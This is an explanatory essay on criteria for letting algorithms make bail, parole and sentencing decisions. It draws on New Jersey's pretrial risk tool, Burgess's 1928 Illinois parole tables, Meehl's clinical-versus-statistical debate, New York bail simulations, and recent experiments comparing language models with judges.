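# Criteria for delegating decisions that affect individual liberty to algorithms

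## The question, the three criteria and the kinds of delegation

Courts, prisons and public agencies use algorithms to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who leaves prison early and who owes the state money. Some of these algorithms are checklists that add up points for a person's age and past convictions. Others are statistical models fitted to many thousands of old cases. An agency delegates a decision when it lets an algorithm settle all or part of what an official would otherwise decide. Whether it should do so depends on at least three things: how repetitive the task is, how valuable the interest at stake is, and whether anyone may treat a person's freedom as a quantity to optimise.

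In the narrow sense, liberty is physical freedom. Article 6 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people against arbitrary loss of it, and *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) names criminal justice as an area where algorithms directly affect that right. A wider sense includes the freedom to live without unfounded demands from the state. In 2013 the Netherlands began using a predictive algorithm to detect welfare fraud. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithm's use led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents and to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Debts that large can restrict a family's life for years. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse.

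### One decision, taken apart

New Jersey's procedure for people awaiting trial shows how many separate things can be delegated. The state used to rely on cash bail. A one-day count in 2012 found that 12 percent of the people in its county jails were there because they could not post $2,500 or less, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024. Since January 2017, the state has largely replaced cash bail with a judgement about risk.

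Somebody first has to gather the facts. After an arrest, the police issue either a summons, which lets the person go home, or (with a judicial officer's approval) a warrant, which sends the person to jail for a day or two. For those in jail, court staff then prepare a Public Safety Assessment, a largely automated tool that draws on nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates.

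The tool then estimates risk by weighting the factors. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a flag for an elevated risk of violence.

A risk score can't determine a decision until someone sets a cut-off. In New Jersey, people write and revise the framework that turns scores and charges into a recommendation about release. In June 2022 the governor signed a law that requires court staff to recommend "no release" for certain gun charges, so lawmakers themselves moved the cut-off for those defendants. The state's Supreme Court updated the framework to match, as the New Jersey Judiciary (2022) explained in a directive that August.

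The next step is the decision. The New Jersey Judiciary told state legislators in 2026 that a judge may hold someone in jail only if the prosecutor files a motion asking for it; otherwise the law requires release. If the prosecutor does file, the judge hears both sides and rules. On appeal, a higher court reviews whether the first judge got it right.

Software could take over any of these five tasks. In New Jersey, it calculates the risk and does much of the fact-gathering, and people do the rest. The question "should an algorithm decide who goes to jail?" is too broad to answer well, because a person might accept automated fact-gathering but reject an automated threshold.

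### How much the algorithm settles

The New Jersey tool produces an advisory score, meaning an output that an official must or may consider but can depart from. *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2017), a leaflet the courts published when the system was new, calls it a myth that an algorithm has replaced judges and says that only a judge can order release or detention.

That is accurate about formal power, but some advice is harder to disregard than other advice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an Austrian tool for assessing the job prospects of unemployed people. Caseworkers needed a superior's permission to overrule it. The paper also examines Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where suspects could at first decline to have a risk score made with COMPAS, a commercial tool. Going without a score would have raised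 questions, so having one soon became standard practice, and the option to decline eventually disappeared.

Under a gatekeeping rule, a score alone decides whether a person's case gets a hearing. A parole system might, for example, let only prisoners with a low score appear before the board. The board would keep full discretion over the prisoners it sees and have none over the others, who might have won a hearing. A gate that lets people skip a hearing they would have won is very different. Harris County, Texas, for example, screens some arrested people before any bail hearing, and they are released without one if the magistrate agrees with the screening.

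When an algorithm makes the full decision, its output takes effect without an official considering the individual case. New Jersey did something close to this in 2021, when a state law required the automatic expungement (erasure from the record) of convictions for possessing or distributing marijuana.

### Where the rule comes from

How much an algorithm decides is separate from where its rule came from. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three origins, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

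In rule execution, software applies criteria that a legislature or agency has already fixed. This addresses an old complaint about bureaucracies, that two people with identical files get different answers depending on the clerk. But programmers have to translate the policy into code, and they make errors or fill gaps in a vague policy with a policy of their own. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years based on evidence from flawed software. A fixed form also cannot record facts that its designers did not foresee. In one American system for allotting state-paid caregivers, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

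Where officials have used judgement without written criteria, a learning algorithm can find a formula that reproduces their past decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County on whether to release a person on a personal bond or to demand a secured one, which generally means paying to get out. For each of 21 magistrates, they fitted a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. For 17 of them, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the rulings. This somewhat overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18 percent of cases that no good tree could predict.

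Manchanda and colleagues found a problem for imitation when they compared magistrates with one another. On similar cases, a magistrate's own rulings matched about 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The models of one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. An agency that wanted to automate "what our judges do" would therefore have to pick one judge or average them, which might produce a policy that none of them follows. The researchers would use the trees to find inconsistencies and train magistrates, not to replace them.

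In predictive optimisation, an agency chooses an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest, uses a computer to find the traits that predict it in past data, and then decides about individuals based on the prediction. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see two advantages in this approach. Each criterion must help predict the outcome, and the agency must state its target openly, whereas a committee drafting rules can leave its aims obscure. But the target is rarely the same as the goal. Police records count arrests, for example, and many crimes never lead to one. The data also lack information on what people in jail would have done if released, so nobody can check the predictions for them. Haeri and colleagues point out that closing this gap would take an experiment in which courts release every suspect, which no one would want to run.

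Wang and colleagues go further and hold that any use of predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws. One of their examples is the Public Safety Assessment. Its makers built it on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Thresholds that made sense for the original population then lead judges to detain too many people. A county that adopts the tool can partly answer this objection only if it compares the scores with what released defendants actually do, as New Jersey's courts do each year.

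### Scores, thresholds and errors in 100 people

A risk score is an estimate, computed from a person's recorded traits, of the chance that the person will do something. The threshold is the score above which officials treat the person differently. A false positive is someone officials wrongly treat as dangerous, and a false negative is someone they wrongly treat as safe.

Real numbers help here. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to support decisions about people in custody. It sorted them by whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none in the next two years. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, report how it did on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. Scaled down to 100 people and rounded, the results were these:

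| | Committed a serious offence | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 6 | 12 (false positives) | 18 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The tool found half of the serious offenders, and two out of three flags were wrong. (Most of the 12 false positives did commit some lesser offence. About two of them committed none.)

For a given score, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Flagging fewer people would reduce the 12 false positives but miss more offenders. HART's developers built this balance into the model from the start, after senior police officers had helped decide that missing a serious offender was the worse mistake. They accepted roughly two false positives for each false negative. Scantamburlo and colleagues rightly treat this as a policy choice, since no amount of data could have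 settled it. Every threshold depends on a judgement about how much prevented harm justifies a given loss of liberty. In Durham, the tool was used in a scheme that offered some offenders an alternative to prosecution. If each flag had meant jail instead, the police would have jailed 18 people to stop six of them from offending.

New Jersey's figures have a similar shape. Among people released before trial from 2021 to 2023, more than 17 percent of those with the violence flag faced a new charge for a violent offence, against about 8 percent of those without it. The New Jersey Judiciary takes this as a sign that the tool works, and as a ranking it does work: the flag marks a group with about twice the risk. It is much weaker as a statement about one person. Of every 100 people with the flag whom judges released, some 83 faced no new violent charge. (Judges had presumably detained some of the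 most dangerous people already, so the share among everyone with the flag may be higher.)

### The three criteria

Repetitiveness is the most technical of the criteria. A task is repetitive when the same question recurs in cases that differ only in ways the record captures. New Jersey produced 54,633 assessments in 2024, all from the same nine factors, and that volume makes it possible to learn a rule and notice when it fails. But volume is not enough. The Harris County researchers read 100 of the rulings that no tree could predict, and every one involved a mistake on a form, charges in another county, or details missing from the structured data. In one pair of cases, both misdemeanour assaults on family members, the magistrate released only one defendant and noted that the reason was the intensity of the violence, which the database had no field for. Ben Green argues more generally in *The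 Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that algorithms are less suitable the more a decision calls for individual discretion, and that machine learning may suit pure prediction problems but not decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations.

The value of the interest depends on how severe the loss is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. When a bank's software wrongly blocks a card, the customer can fix the problem with a phone call. Jail before trial is a far more serious loss. Stuart Rabner, New Jersey's chief justice, wrote in the 2017 leaflet that poor defendants who could not post bail were cut off from their families, might lose their jobs, and came under pressure to plead guilty because of the time they had already served. An acquittal months later does not restore a lost job. High stakes raise the standard of proof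 for any decision-maker, whether human or algorithm. They do not automatically favour a human, since a judge's mistakes harm the defendant just as much.

The last criterion is whether it is legitimate to optimise freedom at all. Predictive detention needs an exchange rate between liberty and other goods, and economists studying New York bail decisions have even put a price on a day in jail. Haeri and colleagues object, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, that a state should not trade equal basic liberties for efficiency or other lesser goods. On that view, liberty is a side constraint, a limit on what may be done to a person even when breaking it would do more good. The US Supreme Court allowed some detention for public safety in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), so American law does not treat the limit as absolute. The objection also applies to a judge who jails a man on a hunch about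 what he might do, since the judge makes the same trade without stating the rate.

The criteria can point in different directions, as four tasks show.

| Task | How repetitive? | How valuable is the interest? | Does it optimise freedom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious card payments | Very | Low: US customers are liable for at most $50 under certain conditions | No; the bank mostly weighs its own costs |
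| Expunging marijuana convictions under a fixed rule | Very | Considerable: a criminal record | No; the legislature has already decided |
| Jailing people before trial on predicted risk | Very on paper, less so at the hearing | Very high, and partly irreversible | Yes, and its legitimacy is in dispute |
| Sentencing a convicted person | Partly | Very high, often for years | Yes, if predicted risk lengthens the sentence |

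Card payments are easy to delegate and sentencing is hard by every criterion. Expungement affects a valuable interest, and the case for automating it is strong because the law already defines who qualifies and a slow clerk leaves people with records that the legislature meant to erase. Pretrial detention is harder to place because its decisions are repetitive enough for a formula to do tolerably well, but that doesn't settle whether a court may jail someone based on a forecast.

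## Illinois parole tables, 1928: what repeated decisions make possible

The idea of forecasting a prisoner's behavior with a formula is about a century old. In the mid-1920s Illinois held more than seven thousand prisoners, most of them serving sentences that set a range of years instead of a fixed term. A supervisor of paroles and three assistants decided when each one could leave. According to the legal scholar Harcourt (2003), they spent two or three minutes with a prisoner, if they reviewed his case at all, and the files were so disorganized that a researcher might need a day or more to sort out one of them. Politicians and hired lawyers lobbied for particular men. In 1927 the state enlarged the board to ten members, and its chairman asked three professors to study how parole worked. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, proposed running parole more like life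 insurance.

### How Burgess built the table

Burgess took the records of 3,000 men whom the board had paroled, 1,000 from each of three institutions (Joliet, Menard and Pontiac). He started with releases at the end of 1924 and counted backwards, so at least two and a half years had passed since each man's release. He asked which recorded facts were associated with breaking parole. The facts he examined included the offence, the number of accomplices, the father's nationality, marital status, criminal record, work record, punishments in prison and "social type", with labels such as hobo, gangster and farm boy.

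The scoring was simple enough to do by hand. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains that Burgess sorted the men into classes under each of 21 factors and worked out the violation rate for each class. A man got one point for every factor on which his class had a lower rate than his institution's average, and nothing otherwise. For the 1,000 Joliet men, the points and the violations lined up like this:

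| Points | Men | Number who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

Dolan, an invented Joliet prisoner, worked on and off before his arrest, which his file records as irregular work. Men in that class violated parole 24.3 percent of the time, below the Joliet average of 28.4 percent, so he gets a point. A man with regular work, at 12.2 percent, would also get one point, and a man with only casual work, at 30.3 percent, would get none. Dolan drinks, and a clerk enters him as a drunkard, a class with a violation rate of 22.7 percent, so he gets another point. If he earns eight more on the other nineteen factors, he has ten, and 34.1 percent of the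 men with ten points violated parole.

If the clerk had called Dolan a ne'er-do-well, the label for men who were always in trouble but didn't live entirely by crime, he would have been in a class with a rate of 63 percent. He would have dropped to nine points and joined a group with a rate of 43.9 percent, although nothing about him had changed. Vold pointed out that one man could be a hobo, a drunkard, a drug addict and a gangster at once, and he doubted that anyone else would sort 1,000 cases the way Burgess had.

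Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the method to a school of thought that ranked offenders from normal to incorrigible, and note that the neighbourhood factor had separate categories for black neighbourhoods. Almost all the factors were fixed by the time of sentencing. Only the punishment record reflected how a man behaved in prison, so a prisoner who learned a trade and gave up drink could hardly improve his score, even though parole was supposed to reward that kind of change.

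Illinois adopted the method anyway, and from 1933 it employed sociologists to calculate the odds for each man who came up for parole. The score was advisory, and the board also read a psychiatrist's report, checked whether the man had a job waiting and heard him in person. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned that the figure "does not serve its purpose if it is used too mechanically". Nearly a century later, Louisiana's parole law allows a score to prevent a prisoner from getting a hearing.

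### How well it predicted

Burgess compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). One psychiatrist was correct for 85 percent of the men expected to succeed and 30 percent of those expected to fail. The other was correct for 80 percent and 51 percent. Burgess predicted success for every man with at least ten points and failure for the rest. He was correct for 86 percent of the men he expected to succeed and 51 percent of those he expected to fail. He also made a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

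This comparison overstates the table's accuracy. The 86 and 51 percent come from the Joliet figures above, and Burgess had used those same men's outcomes to decide which traits earned a point. A fair test requires men whose outcomes were not used to build the table, and later tests of this kind gave much weaker results. The sociologist Schuessler reviewed them in *Parole Prediction* (1955). One researcher built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on 2,838 men released over the following six months, and the rates no longer progressed steadily from one level to the next. Another checked an Illinois table from 1938 against men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every level, these men violated parole less often than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average.

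Schuessler also reports a calculation that 22 published tables reduced errors by an average of only 16 percent, compared with assuming that every man would do what most men did. The Joliet table shows why the gain was so small. It separated the extremes well, but most of the men were in between, and only 110 of the 1,000 were in groups where more than half violated parole. Predicting that only those 110 would violate parole gives roughly 240 errors, against about 285 from predicting that nobody would.

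Burgess thought the tables had proved useful. He said in 1936 that violations at one institution were 24.4 percent below expectation, and he credited careful selection by the board and better supervision. He may have been right, but an outdated table can also overpredict violations, and later checks suggest that the Illinois tables went out of date quickly.

### Meehl's question and seventy years of answers

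In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl generalized Burgess's comparison. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. A clinician weighs it informally, while a statistical rule combines it by a fixed procedure based on how often things happened in the past. Meehl concluded that the statistical method would never do worse if both methods used the same information and the problem had a small set of possible outcomes. He had about a dozen studies besides Burgess's, and he kept collecting them for decades.

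Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support a slightly weaker claim. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46 percent of them, the two methods were within about five points in 48 percent, and the clinician was clearly better in less than 6 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that the statistical method did better in 52 percent of 48 predictions, the two were about even in 38 percent, and the clinician did better in 10 percent.

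A five-point advantage means that the formula gets 70 cases in 100 right where a clinician gets 65. That gain matters if the decision recurs thousands of times, but the formula still gets 30 wrong, and in nearly half of the comparisons by Grove and colleagues the two methods performed about equally. When the formula did better, it was more often by a wide margin. These studies are old, but nobody has overturned them. Recht, who is critical of how people use the finding, still considers it about as robust as any in social science. His main caution about accuracy is that rules go out of date, as in Illinois, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working.

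### Why repetition helps

Burgess could build a table because the parole board repeatedly made the same kind of decision. The first benefit of this repetition was a large number of cases. In a group of 88 men, chance typically moves the violation rate by about five percentage points in either direction. In a group of ten, it moves the rate by about fifteen, so a difference between two such groups may be due to chance alone.

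The cases also have to be alike in ways that a file can record. A man's age and work record are easy to put on a form. His manner when he talks about his victim usually isn't, and somebody has to describe or score it before a formula can use it. The outcome must be countable too. Parole meets this condition because within a few years the man has either violated it or not, whereas there is no comparable date on which everyone learns whether a judge's sentence was just.

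When all of this is in place, errors become visible, which may be the most useful thing about repetition. Researchers could tell that the 1938 table was too pessimistic because new men kept leaving prison and someone kept recording how they did. One of the researchers, Lloyd Ohlin, then found that violations in the first year had a steady relation to the total over five years, so the state could correct the table annually without waiting for the full period.

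The last ingredient is scoring by average, and Recht shows with a little algebra how much work it does. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share who go on to violate parole. Under Meehl's rules, a forecaster has to give everyone in that group the same forecast, *p*. Suppose the penalty for each forecast is its squared distance from what happens, counting a violation as 1 and no violation as 0. The average penalty for the group is then

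*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In Dolan's group *q* is 0.341. Forecasting 0.341 for every man costs 0.225 on average, calling each one a coin toss costs 0.25, and declaring that none will fail costs 0.341. A different penalty can lead to a different best forecast, but that forecast still depends only on the penalty and on *q*. Nothing else about Dolan can improve it.

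### The rigged game and the broken leg

Recht concludes that the statistical rule wins almost by definition. Once people agree to ask a multiple-choice question, to use only machine-readable data and to judge forecasters by their average success, the best procedure is bound to be statistical. He calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the game as rigged. He doesn't dispute the meta-analyses, and he thinks statistical rules can usefully support a decision-maker. But he disputes the step from "more accurate on average" to "should decide". Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about his own case than about the average. Recht also expects heavy use of such rules to wear down the expertise of the people who follow them.

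As Recht acknowledges, the algebra identifies the best forecast only for someone who already knows *q*. A real parole board has just the old rates, and in Illinois those turned out to be wrong within a few years. The success of formulas in practice is therefore partly an empirical finding, and it depends on the future resembling the past. The rest of the argument seems right to methodologists and critics only if they remember that it concerns the terms on which forecasts are judged. A parole board may legitimately care about things that a record of violations doesn't show, such as whether a man has earned his release.

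Meehl anticipated the objection that a table can miss a decisive fact about a particular case. In his famous example, a table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the table. The intensity of an assault was a fact of this kind for the Harris County magistrate.

Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but replied that they may also imagine them. He proposed counting how often a clinician is right when he says that a case is different so, in Meehl's words, "always the actuary will have the final word". On this view, a clinician who does worse than the table in those cases should stop overriding it.

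This advice is good for a parole board, but it has limits. A board that releases 200 men despite poor odds in the table can check a few years later how they did. It can't learn how the men it kept in prison despite good odds would have done on release, so nobody can score the overrides that keep people in prison. Other overrides, such as releasing a dying man out of mercy, aren't forecasts and so can't turn out to be false.

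### Repetition after language models

Repetition might matter to delegation for two reasons. It might mark the limit of what machines can do, with formulas deciding routine cases and people deciding unusual ones. Meehl believed something like this, since he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Or repetition might matter because it lets people check the machine. For most of the twentieth century nobody had to choose between these reasons, because no machine could handle an unusual case. Language models can now read a file, apply precedent and write a reasoned ruling, and several experiments have compared them with judges.

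Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case and varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students had, while the professional judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model behave more like the judges.

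Whether the model did better or worse than the judges depends on what a judge is for. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran argue that AI should support human judgement, not replicate it. Others might reply that a defendant's likeability should not affect an appeal. The experiment can't settle this, because it measures how the model differs from the judges, and there is no agreed right answer to compare either with.

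Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, did have one. Lawtee describes the set-up in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* A passenger is hurt in a car accident, and versions of the case differ in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties are, and whether the law is a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the 61 federal judges did not. That is a strong result on a technical question of law, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

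Sentencing is harder to score because the correct sentence is unknown, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper takes this to suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. Recht's objection applies fully here. Suppose five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. The average is 6 years, and the judges miss it by a mean of 2.4 years. A program that always answers "7 years" misses it by one. The program scores better than the judges even though it involves no judgment about what sentence is just, and if all five judges are too harsh, its sentence is too harsh as well. The paper's result is decent evidence that the models are consistent, which has some value when sentences vary this much.

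Even consistency holds only within one model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Two Harris County magistrates chosen at random agreed more often than these two models did. A court that delegated such a question would determine most of the answers by its choice of supplier.

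So machines are no longer limited to routine work in legal reasoning. Their decisions still need checking, but the experiments change what that requires. *Silicon Formalism* could grade its answers without waiting for any outcome because the law supplied the right answer. The same is true when software applies a fixed rule, such as a formula for a release date. Language models also allow artificial repetition, because a tester can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one fact. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) did this with five models and found that they favoured virtuous victims more than people do, but that prestige, such as a person's occupation or employer, affected their judgments slightly less. Tests like these can expose a bias, but they can't show that a six-year sentence was right or that a particular prisoner would have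 stayed out of trouble.

Nobody can check a judge's one-off rulings by counting either, as a defender of delegation can fairly point out. But judges differ, and one judge's mistake usually affects only her own cases until a colleague or an appeal court with a different view catches it. If every court relied on the same model, a mistake in the model would recur in every similar case, and an appeal court that consulted the model would probably repeat it.

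## New York bail decisions and the price of a day in jail

The best evidence that an algorithm could outdo judges on real decisions about liberty comes from bail hearings in New York City. Arrests there between November 2008 and November 2013 led to about 1.46 million cases, and in 758,027 of them a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on these cases to predict what a defendant would do if released. They then simulated using the algorithm's ranking to decide who went to jail.

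In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. In these figures, "crime" means missing a court date, because New York judges were supposed to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear. Crime in the ordinary sense also fell in every category, including violent crime, and the city could have had these gains while reducing racial disparities.

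In a hypothetical city, judges jail 250 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 750 they release miss a court date. At best, the algorithm could either reduce the missed dates to about 90 while still jailing 250 people, or jail only about 145 people while keeping the missed dates at 120.

This is one of the strongest arguments for optimisation because it doesn't seem to require agreement on how much liberty is worth. Officials can choose the first option if they care only about court attendance, or the second if they care only about liberty. Those who care about both would prefer some point in between to what the judges did.

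However, these gains are for the city as a whole, and people jailed because of the algorithm do not benefit. With the jailing rate held constant, the algorithm reduces missed court dates by jailing some people whom a judge would have released and releasing others in their place. A court could avoid this problem by using the ranking only to release people whom a judge would have jailed, but it would then have to accept a few more missed court dates.

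### Outcomes that nobody observed

Like other bail data, the New York data do not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. These defendants may also be riskier than released defendants with identical files, because judges may have seen something that the files lack, such as their behaviour in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because New York assigns cases to judges roughly at random within each courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100, of whom 15 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm then picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten missed court, 80 people remain free, of whom nine missed court. The algorithm has jailed as many people as the strict judge, with a quarter fewer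 missed court dates. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the algorithm chose only among people the lenient judge had released.

This comparison only tests which additional defendants a lenient judge should have jailed, but cutting the jail population by two fifths means freeing people whom judges jailed. Any simulation has to predict their behavior from that of released defendants with similar records, and the estimate is too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing them that the records don't show.

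Judges may also have been pursuing other aims. A judge who worries mainly about violence or racial inequality will look incompetent if someone grades her only on missed court dates. It therefore matters that violent crime also fell in the simulation and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. Without those checks, the algorithm might have outperformed the judges only because it was given a simpler task.

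Even a perfect simulation would describe a court that follows every recommendation, whereas real judges depart from them, sometimes often. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive tool is a policy change whose effects depend on how officials respond to it, and that accuracy on old data is a poor guide to those effects. In one large pilot study, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's suggestions about which job programme would suit each unemployed client. A simulation also holds everything else constant, but in 2019 New York changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, so today's judges make a different decision from the one the algorithm was designed to improve. The idea still went beyond simulation, as a nonprofit, the Criminal Justice Agency, supported the construction of a New York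 City algorithm at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge.

### How many judges make mistakes

The simulated gains are possible only if judges misjudge risk. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same records to find out how many judges do. Their test allows for judges who prefer to be lenient with young defendants, or who learn things at the hearing that no database contains. It counts a pattern of rulings as a systematic mistake only if no such preference or information could explain it.

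Suppose a judge's leniency depends only on age. Among defendants over 25, she should jail the riskiest and release the rest. Rambachan and Ludwig sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and used the random assignment of cases to calculate the highest rate at which the people a judge jailed could have missed court. If she jails some people over 25 who would have missed court at most 20 percent of the time, and releases others over 25 who miss it 35 percent of the time, no private information can explain her decisions.

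Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20 percent of these judges, or five of them, made systematic mistakes. The typical error was to treat low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. When they hypothetically replaced these judges with a statistical rule, the results were at least as good across a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against jail.

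The test still depends on an assumption about which facts may legitimately sway a judge. A single mother may be more likely to miss court because she has nobody to look after her children, and a judge may be more reluctant to jail her for the same reason. Family circumstances aren't in the data, so a judge who often ruled this way could appear to misjudge risk when she was being humane. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this, repeat the test under several assumptions about judges' preferences, and get similar results.

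For as many as 20 of the 25 judges, the test found no proof of mistakes. Some of them may still make mistakes that such a lenient test can't detect, but the finding supports helping particular judges more clearly than replacing all of them. Rambachan and Ludwig expect judges to keep the final decision.

### Detain when *p* exceeds *c*

An algorithm that ranks defendants perfectly still gives no answer to the question of how many to jail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, show why with a short formula. They count the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtract the cost of the detentions. The result, which they call the immediate utility of a detention rule, is

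*u*(*d*, *c*) = E[*d*(*X*)(*p* − *c*)]

*X* is the recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal history. The rule *d* turns those facts into a decision, so *d*(*X*) is 1 if the court detains the person, 0 if it releases him, and a value in between if it decides partly by lot. *p* is the probability that a person with those facts would commit a violent crime if released. *c* is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented, and lies between 0 and 1. E is the average over all defendants who come before the court.

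A released defendant adds nothing to the total, because *d*(*X*) is 0. A detained defendant adds *p* − *c*, which is positive if *p* exceeds *c* and negative if *p* is smaller. The total is therefore highest when the court detains everyone whose *p* exceeds *c* and releases everyone else. As an example, the last three columns give the value of detaining each of three imaginary defendants.

| Defendant | *p* | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 |
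|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Blake | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Casey | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

With *c* at 0.1, the court jails Blake and Casey. At 0.3 it jails only Casey, and at 0.5 it jails nobody. The forecasts are the same in every column. A better algorithm with more data would estimate *p* more accurately, but somebody would still have to choose *c*, much as senior police officers in Durham helped to choose the balance of errors in HART.

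Setting *c* at 0.1 means being willing to jail up to ten people to prevent one violent crime. It also means treating a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive, because jailing a harmless person counts as a loss of 0.1, while releasing a violent one forgoes a net benefit of 1 − 0.1, or 0.9.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad, so a shove that leads to an assault charge weighs as much as a murder. It also assigns the same cost to every detention. Both simplifications are easy to relax mathematically, but estimating a separate cost for each person is difficult and could be unfair. A defendant with a well-paid job and a family would be counted as losing more from a month in jail than a homeless man without work, so using individual costs would make it easier to jail the homeless man at the same level of risk.

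Someone also has to decide, as with *c*, how much weight to give fairness between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a court seeking only to maximise the total should apply one threshold to everybody. In data from Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more than twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. If a court wants equal detention rates for both groups, or equal false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each. It might jail white defendants at a risk of 10 percent and black defendants only at 20 percent. Separate thresholds reduce public safety somewhat and hold people to different standards because of their race, but a single threshold can leave large racial gaps in who goes to jail.

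American law mostly does not specify these numbers. The Supreme Court has allowed detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it has not said how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to estimate the relative weight of the two by asking people.

### What a day in jail is worth

Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare jail directly with being the victim of a crime. Economists usually value a harm by asking how much money people would pay to avoid it, but that works badly here because a rich person can pay far more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

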